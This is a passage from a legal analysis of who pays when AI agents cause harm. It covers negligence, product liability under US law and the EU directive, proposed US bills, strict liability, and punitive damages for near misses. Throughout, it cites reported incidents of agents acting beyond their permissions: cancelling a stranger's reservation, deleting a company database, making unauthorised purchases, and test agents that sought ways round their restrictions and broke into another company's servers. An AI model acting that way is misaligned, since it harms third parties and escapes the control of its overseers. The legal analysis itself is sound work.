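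The taskforce also discusses *Fairchild* (2002), in which the House of Lords let workers with an asbestos-related cancer recover from employers who had materially increased their risk, even though scientists could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer. Courts have not used that approach outside personal injury, so applying it to a deleted database would be a stretch.

A court can also reduce damages if the victim was partly to blame. In the taskforce's example, someone follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer route exists.

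The statement does not bind any court, and the taskforce warned readers not to rely on it in particular circumstances. It may still influence courts considerably. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Few AI cases have reached the English courts, so lawyers have little else to cite.

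### Proving carelessness from the outside

Victims can often show what an agent did, but not what happened inside the company that built it. Lior told Axios that courts "need not always pierce the black box". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Common-law courts have long allowed such inferences for kinds of accident that do not normally happen without negligence.

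Courts can infer carelessness when a driver runs a red light because everyone knows that careful drivers stop. They have no similar experience of how careful developers' agents behave. The dozens of incidents that METR has documented could mean that the whole industry was careless or that even careful developers cannot yet prevent such behavior. Carelessness is easier to infer from ordinary mistakes in setting up an agent. If a test that should be offline has a live internet connection, someone probably failed to check.

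Ramakrishnan proposes a broader rule for US courts, borrowed from product liability. If a model does something much like a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. The rule would help a victim like Hugging Face, which did not know how OpenAI had trained or monitored its agents.

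Missing records do not necessarily protect a company. The UK taskforce thinks that if a defendant's failure to keep information made the facts uncertain, an English court could draw inferences against the defendant or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Herbosch regards keeping accurate performance logs as part of careful development.

A company that was clearly careless can still win a negligence case if the harm would have happened anyway. A token with narrower access would clearly have saved the database at PocketOS, but it is much harder to know whether another month of safety training would have stopped an agent from breaking into a server. The taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. This suits agents better than people, because an expert can run a model a thousand times with and without a safeguard and count the break-ins.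 The method works only if the developer has kept the old model and someone can rebuild the websites and files that the agent encountered.

The defendant might also argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. California's AB 316 appears to limit that argument, and it is unlikely to succeed in England, given the taskforce's view of autonomous acts, unless the kind of act was unforeseeable.

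### Where a standard can come from

Courts usually start with what others in the same business do, but this has never given them much guidance on software. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that lawyers have struggled to build negligence claims against software developers because the standard of care is hard to define. An essay in Noema argues that AI developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions. On this view, if OpenAI had done the usual testing before release, it would probably escape liability for a scam that someone ran on a jailbroken model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

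That may correctly predict the outcome of many cases, but it understates what courts can do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost coal barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Judge Hand held these owners responsible because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. OpenAI therefore could not excuse poor isolation of its tests just by pointing out that Anthropic's models had also reached the internet.

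The tugboat case was relatively easy because cheap radios already existed and clearly worked. Courts will find it harder to criticize a whole industry for not using a safeguard that researchers are still developing.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing their models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards if they find any. These can show what a company considered necessary and feasible. But a company's own promises should not be treated as the legal standard, because the company could then reduce its liability by promising less. A developer's practices are more useful as evidence against other developers. When Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, it showed that a leading developer could do this. US federal courts generally do not let victims use a defendant's own later improvements to prove negligence,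 but someone suing a different company over a later incident could point to Anthropic's decision.

Legislation can set a firmer standard. In most US states, breaking a safety statute is strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. The EU's AI Act is detailed enough for a court to use. Herbosch cites its requirements that high-risk systems keep logs, allow human oversight and be explainable where appropriate. Some agents may well count as high-risk systems, according to Solicitors Journal. But the National Law Review reported that an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Other duties already apply to developers of general-purpose models, and Solicitors Journal lists managing systemic and cybersecurity risks among them. An English or American court would not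 have to follow the Act, but a lawyer could cite it to show which precautions are practicable.

### Guidance written with agents in mind

Official guidance is not binding, but it makes it harder for a defendant to say that nobody knew what to do. Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents advises organizations to limit an agent's access and tools, make particular people accountable for it, and require human approval at important checkpoints. ASD's August statement gives similar but briefer advice. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covers AI generally and calls for defined human oversight, monitoring once a system is in use, and a way to shut the system down.

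All three would have people decide who is responsible for overseeing a system and keep the ability to intervene. Singapore and ASD would also have a person approve certain actions before they happen, which is the most important point for agents. None of this settles how much care is enough. NIST expressly leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept, the question on which a court would most want help. In May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on legal responsibility for agents. According to Solicitors Journal, the paper found that contract and negligence law may cover many situations but need adapting, and it reached no firm conclusions.

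Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. It is not adequate for the victim of an agent that everyone built and used carefully, because that victim would recover nothing. But in many of the 2026 incidents, not everyone had been careful, and ASD's guidance would help in ordinary cases. If a business in 2027 let an agent cancel strangers' reservations without approval, the guidance would be good evidence that a careful business would have required it, and doing so would have been little burden.

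## Product liability for a defective agent

Someone injured by an exploding soda bottle has to show only that the bottle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that the bottler was careless. If courts treat AI agents as products, victims could sue developers on a similar basis, without establishing what a careful developer would have done.

### Three kinds of defect

US courts recognize three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. A design defect is present in every copy. A failure to warn means the maker left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A maker is liable for harm caused by manufacturing defects however good its quality control was. For designs and warnings, most states apply tests much like negligence, even though product liability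 is called "strict".

The difference between a manufacturing defect and a design defect matters for an agent that usually works well. A bottler whose bottles exploded as rarely as Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests would still have to compensate everyone the bottles injured, no matter how many other bottles were sound. But if a court treats an agent's bad run as a design problem, the good runs count in the developer's favor, because the court weighs the benefits of the whole design against its risks.

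Most product liability claims about agents will probably concern design or warnings rather than manufacturing defects. A victim whose reservation was cancelled by a stranger's agent could argue that the agent had a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle, because the developer never intended it to do that. But the copy that misbehaved was identical to all the others. A true manufacturing defect in software would be something like a damaged file on one server.

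A notice that AI can make mistakes gives users little to act on. If a developer knew from its own tests that its agent sometimes exploited flaws in websites, it could have advised users to require approval before the agent touched anyone else's account. Andrew Bird might have followed that advice, although the stranger on the gym's waiting list would never have seen it. Even a good warning does not generally excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have prevented through a different design.

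### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Bird's agent would probably fail this test, because nobody who asks for a place in a Pilates class expects an attack on the booking system. But California's courts, for example, reserve the test for products that people can judge from everyday experience, and most people have no settled idea of how often an agent should go wrong during four hours of unsupervised coding. Reports of incidents also weaken a victim's case under this test, unlike in negligence, because they lower the level of safety that consumers expect.

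The other test compares the design's risks with those of a reasonable alternative. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that not using it made the product not reasonably safe. Some states require this proof, while California lets victims rely on either test.

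### What an alternative design would be

A safer design is harder to specify for an agent than for a car, where an engineer might propose a stronger fuel tank. The obvious proposal for an agent is a better-trained model, but nobody can point to the part of the training that made Bird's agent cancel a reservation, and training that removes one bad behavior may create another. Comparing the agent with a rival's model is more practical. If the rival's model does the same jobs and breaks into fewer systems, a safer design was feasible, although the developer can reply that the rival's model is worse at something else.

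Changes to the scaffolding are much easier to specify. An agent could ask for approval before it deletes, cancels or pays for anything, or it could be unable to change other people's accounts. An expert could then run the original and modified agents on the same tasks and compare the results. Suppose, hypothetically, that the original agent causes serious harm in 10 of 100,000 tasks, while a version with approval prompts causes it in one and finishes almost as many tasks. A jury could easily conclude that the prompts were a reasonable alternative. The prompts would also probably have prevented the harm in any particular case, since they prevent nine out of ten such harms.

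If the alternative reduced the harmful tasks only from ten to seven, it might still be well worth adopting. But a victim would struggle to prove causation, because there is only a 30% chance that it would have prevented their injury. Product liability therefore works better for safeguards that reliably block a type of action than for training that makes bad behavior somewhat rarer.

### The EU's revised directive

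The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer, as does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own name.

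Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to propose an alternative design, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that gives a product the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. The preamble only guides interpretation, but this passage directly counters the argument that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so the executive whom Matthias's elevator kept waiting would get nothing for the missed meeting.

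Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They cannot do this if the defect comes from software still under their control, or from a lack of safety updates that they could have supplied. A manufacturer that can send updates still has control. The directive does not require manufacturers to issue updates, but they may be liable if the lack of one makes a product unsafe.

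A substantially modified product counts as a new product, so replacing the model behind an assistant that was on sale before 9 December could bring it under the new rules. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, the change would count as substantial only if it altered the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment, and made the product riskier or created a different hazard.

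Suppose an agent deletes a family's photographs while tidying their computer, and the family sues the developer. If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

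If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. They do not have to explain how the model works. The developer can no longer win just by withholding its logs, though it can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

**Harm.** The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The family could recover the cost of restoring the photographs, but they may have no loss to claim if they had a free backup. Only people, not companies, can claim for their own losses, so PocketOS and its corporate customers would get nothing. Data used even partly for work is also excluded. A freelancer could claim for a damaged laptop that she also uses at home, but not for the client files on it.

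People cannot claim under the directive for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, though other laws may cover them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the protection for people with the lack of protection for their money, and notes that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses from their AI agents. The directive's ban on contracts that exclude liability applies only to the kinds of harm it covers.

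Under EU law, a developer can escape liability by proving that even the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect. This defense addresses the case of a careful developer whose agent does something nobody had imagined. It is narrower for developers that keep control of their agents, because the relevant knowledge then includes what researchers learn while that control lasts.

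### Which countries have adopted the rules

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

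*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October, so at least four countries have acted. Austria will almost certainly be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A victim in a late country cannot normally enforce the directive directly against a private company and would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

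National laws also differ. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that Germany, the Netherlands and seven other countries had kept the defense for undiscoverable defects in their laws or drafts. Finland's draft leaves it out, so a claimant could recover damages there for an agent's entirely new kind of failure but might not in Germany. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden may make it easier to show that proof is excessively difficult, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

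### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault easier to prove under national law, without making anyone strictly liable. Courts could have ordered developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. If a victim proved fault that was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI did, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI's behavior. For systems outside the high-risk category, courts could have presumed this only if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

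These rules would have covered businesses and any loss that national law recognizes, including financial loss. They could have helped a company whose servers an agent had attacked, or a customer suing a careless deployer, both of whom gain little from the product rules.

Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. That comparison fits the product directive, which survived. But van Sparrentak also wants a new act to cover the testing and development of AI, where the existing rules have a gap. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, but that Act sets duties and fines and does not give victims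 a right to compensation.

### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

The most important American ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), concerns a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in Florida in February 2024, following months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. Federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in it, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, which suggests that a model's supplier could be liable for an agent that another company builds.

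This well-known ruling has limited legal weight. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other judges do not have to follow her decision. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury or appeals court tested the ruling.

Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. In September, it had argued in one suit that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. State attorneys general have brought their own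 cases, some on theories such as public nuisance that do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

### From conversation to action

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) helps show how far product liability applies to agents. Two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, because product liability does not cover ideas. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because it saw the charts as technical tools similar to a compass.

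An agent that cancels a reservation is much closer to the compass than to the encyclopedia. The command that deleted PocketOS's database expressed no idea anyone would want to protect as free speech. A ruling that a chatbot is a product should therefore extend to agents fairly easily, but a ruling that protects a chatbot's words mostly should not. Some cases will be mixed, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which was both a statement and an action. A court could also treat an agent that a company hosts for subscribers as a service, and services traditionally fall outside product liability.

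Causation may also be simpler to prove for agents than for chatbots. In the chatbot cases, a person acted between the software's output and the death, whereas an agent can do the damage itself. The type of harm is the bigger obstacle for victims of agents. The chatbot suits concern deaths, which product liability has always covered, but most of the known harm from agents in 2026 was to data, money and staff time.

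### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would settle whether AI is a product by classifying AI systems as products by statute. It would also give victims a federal right to sue. Senators Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and, like the AI AGENT Act, will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends.

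Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for selling or distributing a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. In the last case, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". The bill's definition of design includes unexpected skills and behaviors that appear in the system, so a developer could hardly argue that an agent's unexpected behavior was not part of its design.

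Under the bill, a victim who alleges a careless design would have to prove a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not define this term. The bill does not expressly require proof of an alternative design for the strict liability claim, but it also does not specify how courts should identify a defective condition in that claim, so they might require such proof anyway.

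**Deployers.** A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A company that carelessly gave an agent too much access, but otherwise used it as the developer intended, would meet neither condition. It could still face a negligence claim under state law. If the developer was before the court and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss such a deployer from the federal case.

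If the developer was insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer the claim, the deployer could be liable in its place and then seek repayment from the developer. This makes sense for a US company that resells a foreign agent, but the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system, even for personal purposes. An American in Bird's position, running a free agent from a project with no money, might be liable in place of the agent's developers, although a court might hold the model's supplier liable first.

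The bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, which goes well beyond traditional product liability. Its findings mention harm to businesses, but only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general could sue. A self-employed person could sue over lost bookings, but an incorporated car-rental firm apparently could not. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, confirms that it would apply to new lawsuits even if the harm occurred before enactment, so individuals could use it for incidents from 2026.

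### Harm that product liability does not reach

Under US law, product liability generally requires injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself. A firm that loses sales because an agent erased its supplier's records therefore usually has no claim. It might have one if it lost its own data, but courts have disagreed in insurance disputes about whether lost data counts as damaged property. The stranger whose reservation Bird's agent cancelled lost neither property nor data, so a claim would fail even if the agent was clearly defective.

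Product liability law may not cover agents that a company uses only in its own research. OpenAI did not sell anyone the versions of its agents that attacked Hugging Face during testing. American strict liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and the AI LEAD Act also judges a defect at the time of sale or distribution. The EU directive goes a little further and covers a product's first commercial use in the EU, even if nobody has sold it. A laboratory in Paris that tested an agent on its own servers might therefore be liable if the agent escaped and wiped a stranger's home computer. Hugging Face still could not claim under the directive, because it is a company.

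Free software is the other large gap. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably covers volunteers on a project like OpenClaw. A business that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for its defects. Software does not qualify for the exemption just because it is free, so a company that publishes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to attract customers could still be liable.

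Once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards. In the EU, a business that substantially modifies a model and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. Under the AI LEAD Act, the original developer would not be strictly liable for harm that the modification alone caused. A developer that hosts its model keeps control of it, so it remains liable for defects that arise later. A developer that releases the weights may avoid some of this liability, even though it can no longer shut down a dangerous copy.

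## Liability without fault, and the ability to pay

A developer that tested and monitored its agents carefully would probably win a negligence case, and product liability might not cover agents it used only in its own research. Under strict liability, it would have to compensate the victim anyway. Common-law courts have long applied this rule to people who keep dangerous animals or do unusually dangerous things, and in 2026 some scholars and lawmakers wanted to extend it to AI agents. But a victim gains little from winning against a company that cannot pay, so the argument for strict liability depends partly on insurance.

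### Tigers and explosives

The usual example of liability without fault is owning a tiger. Many jurisdictions make the owner of a dangerous animal liable for anyone it hurts, even if the owner took precautions, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. The rule covers only the kind of harm that makes the animal dangerous, so a visitor who trips over a sleeping tiger would have to prove that the owner was careless.

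Traditionally, dog owners were strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that their dog was more dangerous than most, and a first bite often gave them that knowledge. Statutes in many US states now make owners liable for the first bite too.

Strict liability for dangerous activities comes from an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. The House of Lords made him pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts developed this into a rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's 1977 restatement, courts consider how likely the activity is to cause harm, how serious the harm would be, whether reasonable care would remove the danger, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs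 the danger. Under the institute's shorter 2010 version, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Courts apply this rule sparingly. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper of a toxic chemical strictly liable after thousands of gallons leaked from a railroad car near Chicago. The court reasoned that careful handling of the car would have prevented the leak, and that negligence law could deal with carelessness.

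### Whether running an agent is abnormally dangerous

Most work that people give to agents would not qualify for liability without fault because it is already too common. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are using agents in more of their operations. Courts also might not count lost data, money or staff time as physical harm. Whether the location is suitable matters little for software that can reach servers anywhere.

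The best argument for strict liability is that nobody knows how to train an agent that never misbehaves. Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that OpenAI's shopping agent bought a reporter eggs without permission despite safeguards designed to prevent that. But a court would also consider precautions outside the model. Narrower access would have protected PocketOS's database, and proper isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. By the reasoning in the railroad case, failures like these are matters for negligence law, and the easier they are to prevent, the weaker the case for treating the activity as abnormally dangerous.

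Tests in which a developer turns off safeguards and sets agents to attack software come closest to blasting, a standard example of an activity that carries liability without fault. Few companies run such tests, and an escaped agent could do serious damage. The parties would probably dispute whether isolation works reliably. Anthropic's models got out through an ordinary configuration error, but OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their restrictions, so a victim could argue that some danger remains even with good isolation.

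Judges may still be reluctant, as Ryan Calo predicted in Axios. A July 2026 study of 559 US federal court opinions found that courts handling AI disputes mostly relied on existing doctrines. Herbosch criticizes the habit of treating AI as uniquely disruptive. American courts faced a similar choice about cars. In 1907, a Georgia court refused to put them in the same class as ferocious animals, because it thought the danger came from the people who drove them. That reasoning fits agents less well, since an agent can do harm even when the person using it behaves sensibly.

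### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have developed a broader comparison with animals, which they call the "canine agentic framework". Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that the framework draws on medieval English law, which distinguished ordinary dogs, dangerous animals with owners, wild foxes and wolves. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organization can answer for them.

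| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | **Pomeranian.** A city's chatbot gives businesses bad legal advice. The city must fix mistakes and compensate victims. | **Fox.** Thousands of developers copy and modify an open-source model. Society mostly tolerates it, but a malicious or extremely careless creator could be liable. |
| **Higher risk** | **Pit bull.** A hospital uses AI to prioritize emergency patients. Regulators watch it more closely, and the hospital can be liable. | **Wolf.** A network of agents earns its own money and creates more agents. Medieval communities killed wolves. |

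The chatbot, New York City's MyCity, is real, and it told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. The framework is useful for showing that a dangerous system becomes a much bigger problem when nobody is accountable for it, but less useful for deciding whether a pit bull's owner should pay for harm the dog causes even if the owner wasn't careless.

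Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents were more like pit bulls that had slipped their leashes. OpenAI had built and launched them, and once it admitted this, Hugging Face knew whom to ask for compensation. The mistake is easy to make because the framework uses "domestication" to mean how responsive a model is to the person or company using it. An agent that ignores its instructions can still have an obvious owner, and a criminal whom nobody can find may be using an obedient one.

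The comparison with dogs also fails because control is divided differently. A dog's owner feeds, trains and handles it, and the breeder is rarely liable for a bite. Andrew Bird was in charge of the model for an afternoon, but Anthropic had trained it and was the only party that could retrain it. A court that followed dog law literally would focus on Bird, who was least able to change the model's behavior.

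Dogs also have individual temperaments, whereas all copies of a model share the same habits. Bird's agent and the one that deleted PocketOS's database reportedly ran on the same model. Harm caused by an agent in Melbourne could therefore put owners of agents running on the same model everywhere on notice, which would make the old dog rule much stricter for agents than for dogs. Yet the danger depends heavily on what each copy can access, so a copy with no tools may be fairly harmless while another with a company's passwords is dangerous.

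### Paying for how much as well as how carefully

The main economic argument for strict liability comes from Steven Shavell's 1980 article *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how much of an activity to do. Strict liability gives it a reason by making it pay for those accidents too.

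Suppose a company uses agents to collect prices from other businesses' websites. It takes every reasonable precaution, but each run still causes an average of $8 of damage to the websites while earning the company $5 (the figures are invented). Under negligence, the company would not be liable, so it would have reason to make a million runs, earning $5 million while others lose $8 million. Under strict liability, it would lose $3 on each run, so it would stop or use its agents only for more valuable jobs. A court applying negligence could in theory reach the same result by finding that a reasonable company would have run fewer agents, but courts rarely judge how much of a lawful activity is reasonable.

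This matters more for agents than for most activities, because a company can start a thousand more of them in minutes. A risk that is tolerable in a single run may be too high across millions of runs.

Strict liability also means that courts need not decide what a careful developer would have done, a question on which there is little agreement. The developer has a reason to adopt any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even one unknown to courts and competitors. It also has less to fear from studying its own agents, because it owes the same compensation whether or not it knew about a risk.

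Lior favors strict liability for now and expects a later shift to negligence. In Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, an interview for the trade publication Insurance Business, she compares AI's current stage to cars before seat belts and airbags. On this view, negligence will work better once developers have discovered equivalent safeguards and people expect them. The history of cars only partly supports this, because American drivers faced negligence claims from the beginning, but her point that negligence works better with established standards still holds. She concedes that her approach is "not popular right now".

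### The CLAIM Act

In the autumn of 2026, politicians in both parties said they wanted AI developers to pay for harm. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Bessent told Congress safety requires that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But under existing US law, a careful creator usually owes nothing. LawAI, a legal research organization, told US senators that courts may be slow to respond to AI's challenges because they can only decide the cases brought before them.

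Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on 7 October that would change this rule. Its full name is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her press release (carried by Targeted News Service). Stanciuc reports that the bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties are people whom contracts do not protect, such as the stranger on the gym's waiting list.

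Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a narrower bill, which would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. If a developer had set such limits and an agent still broke into a server, the server's owner could win a lawsuit under Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, but not under the senators' bill. Trahan had published the CLAIM Act for comment without formally introducing it, so it was further from becoming law than the AI LEAD Act, which had reached a committee.

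### Objections to strict liability

Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A volunteer who publishes an agent earns nothing from the copies and cannot monitor or recall them, so one large award could be ruinous. Lawmakers could limit strict liability to the developers of the most capable models. A threshold based on what a model can do would be better than one based on the size of its developer, because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's. Sam Altman has also warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open-source models. His company competes with those models, so the warning should be treated with caution, though it may still be right.

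If the developer always pays, users have less reason to be careful. A company that gives an agent its master password might expect the developer to cover the damage. Courts could prevent this by reducing the award when the victim was careless, and by letting the developer recover part of what it paid from a careless deployer. In a student comment for the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Pearson (2026) argues instead for giving end users a "negligence shield", because AI models are complex and unpredictable. That seems fair to someone booking a Pilates class, but much less fair to the victims of a business that controlled what its agent could access.

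**Lost services.** Developers do not collect all the benefits of their agents, so a developer that pays for all the harm may withdraw an agent that does more good than harm. Suppose that each run of the price-collecting agents also saves shoppers $6 that the company cannot charge for. The benefits now total $11 against $8 of damage, but under strict liability the company would still stop, because it collects only $5 of those benefits. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because of benefits of this kind. The reply, which is weakest for free services, is that companies can often charge more for a useful service, and that strangers should not have to subsidize it with their losses.

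Kahn also suggests that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for harm a hospital or bank causes with its model may prefer to sell the finished service itself, so that it can control how people use the model. That might make the service safer, but it would leave fewer companies in the market.

Strict liability works best when harms are frequent enough that a company learns from paying for them. If the worst harm is a rare disaster so large that no company could pay for it, the company may have little reason to prevent it. Kahn's summary of the downsides includes the possibility that strict liability would not work.

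### Weil's damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, addresses the last problem in a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, and add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

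Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's loss, and US courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement, reasoning that no court can collect compensation after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or kills everyone. If smaller accidents come from the same dangers, a court can charge the developer for the catastrophic risk whenever one of those accidents happens.

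The award should be large enough that the developer's expected payments match the expected loss from the catastrophe:

D = (p × H) / q

Here D is the punitive award, H is the size of the catastrophe, p is its yearly probability, and q is the yearly probability of a warning accident.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's agents have a 10% chance each year of breaking into a company's servers and doing $2 million of damage. The same tendency gives them a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million a year, but ordinary damages for the break-ins cost the developer an average of $200,000 a year. If courts add $100 million in punitive damages for each break-in, the developer's expected cost rises by $10 million a year. The developer would then be willing to pay several million dollars for a fix that removes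 both risks.

But suppose a $1 million filter would prevent the break-ins without reducing the chance of catastrophe. The developer would buy it to escape the punitive damages, and the $10 million expected loss would remain. The proposal therefore works only if precautions that prevent the small accidents also prevent the large ones. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that small accidents related to catastrophes in this way may be hard to find, and that punitive damages would give developers a noisy signal about what to fix. The signal is noisy partly because the award depends on p, which nobody can measure. In the same case, a jury would award $10 million if it believed the risk was 1 in a million, and $1 billion if it believed the risk was 1 in 10,000.

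The proposal also faces a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. The award in the example is 50 times the compensation. Congress or a state could remove the requirement of malice by statute, but not the constitutional limit.

Even so, Weil's proposal is one of the few that give a developer a financial reason to prevent a disaster it could not pay for. It would be most convincing after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where investigators could establish why the agents attacked and what stopped them from doing more harm.

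### Companies that cannot pay

A company that cannot pay the damages a court might award is judgment-proof, and Shavell showed in 1986 that such companies take too little care. Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected payment is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. A $30 million fix that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but even under strict liability the company would refuse to spend $30 million to save $10 million.

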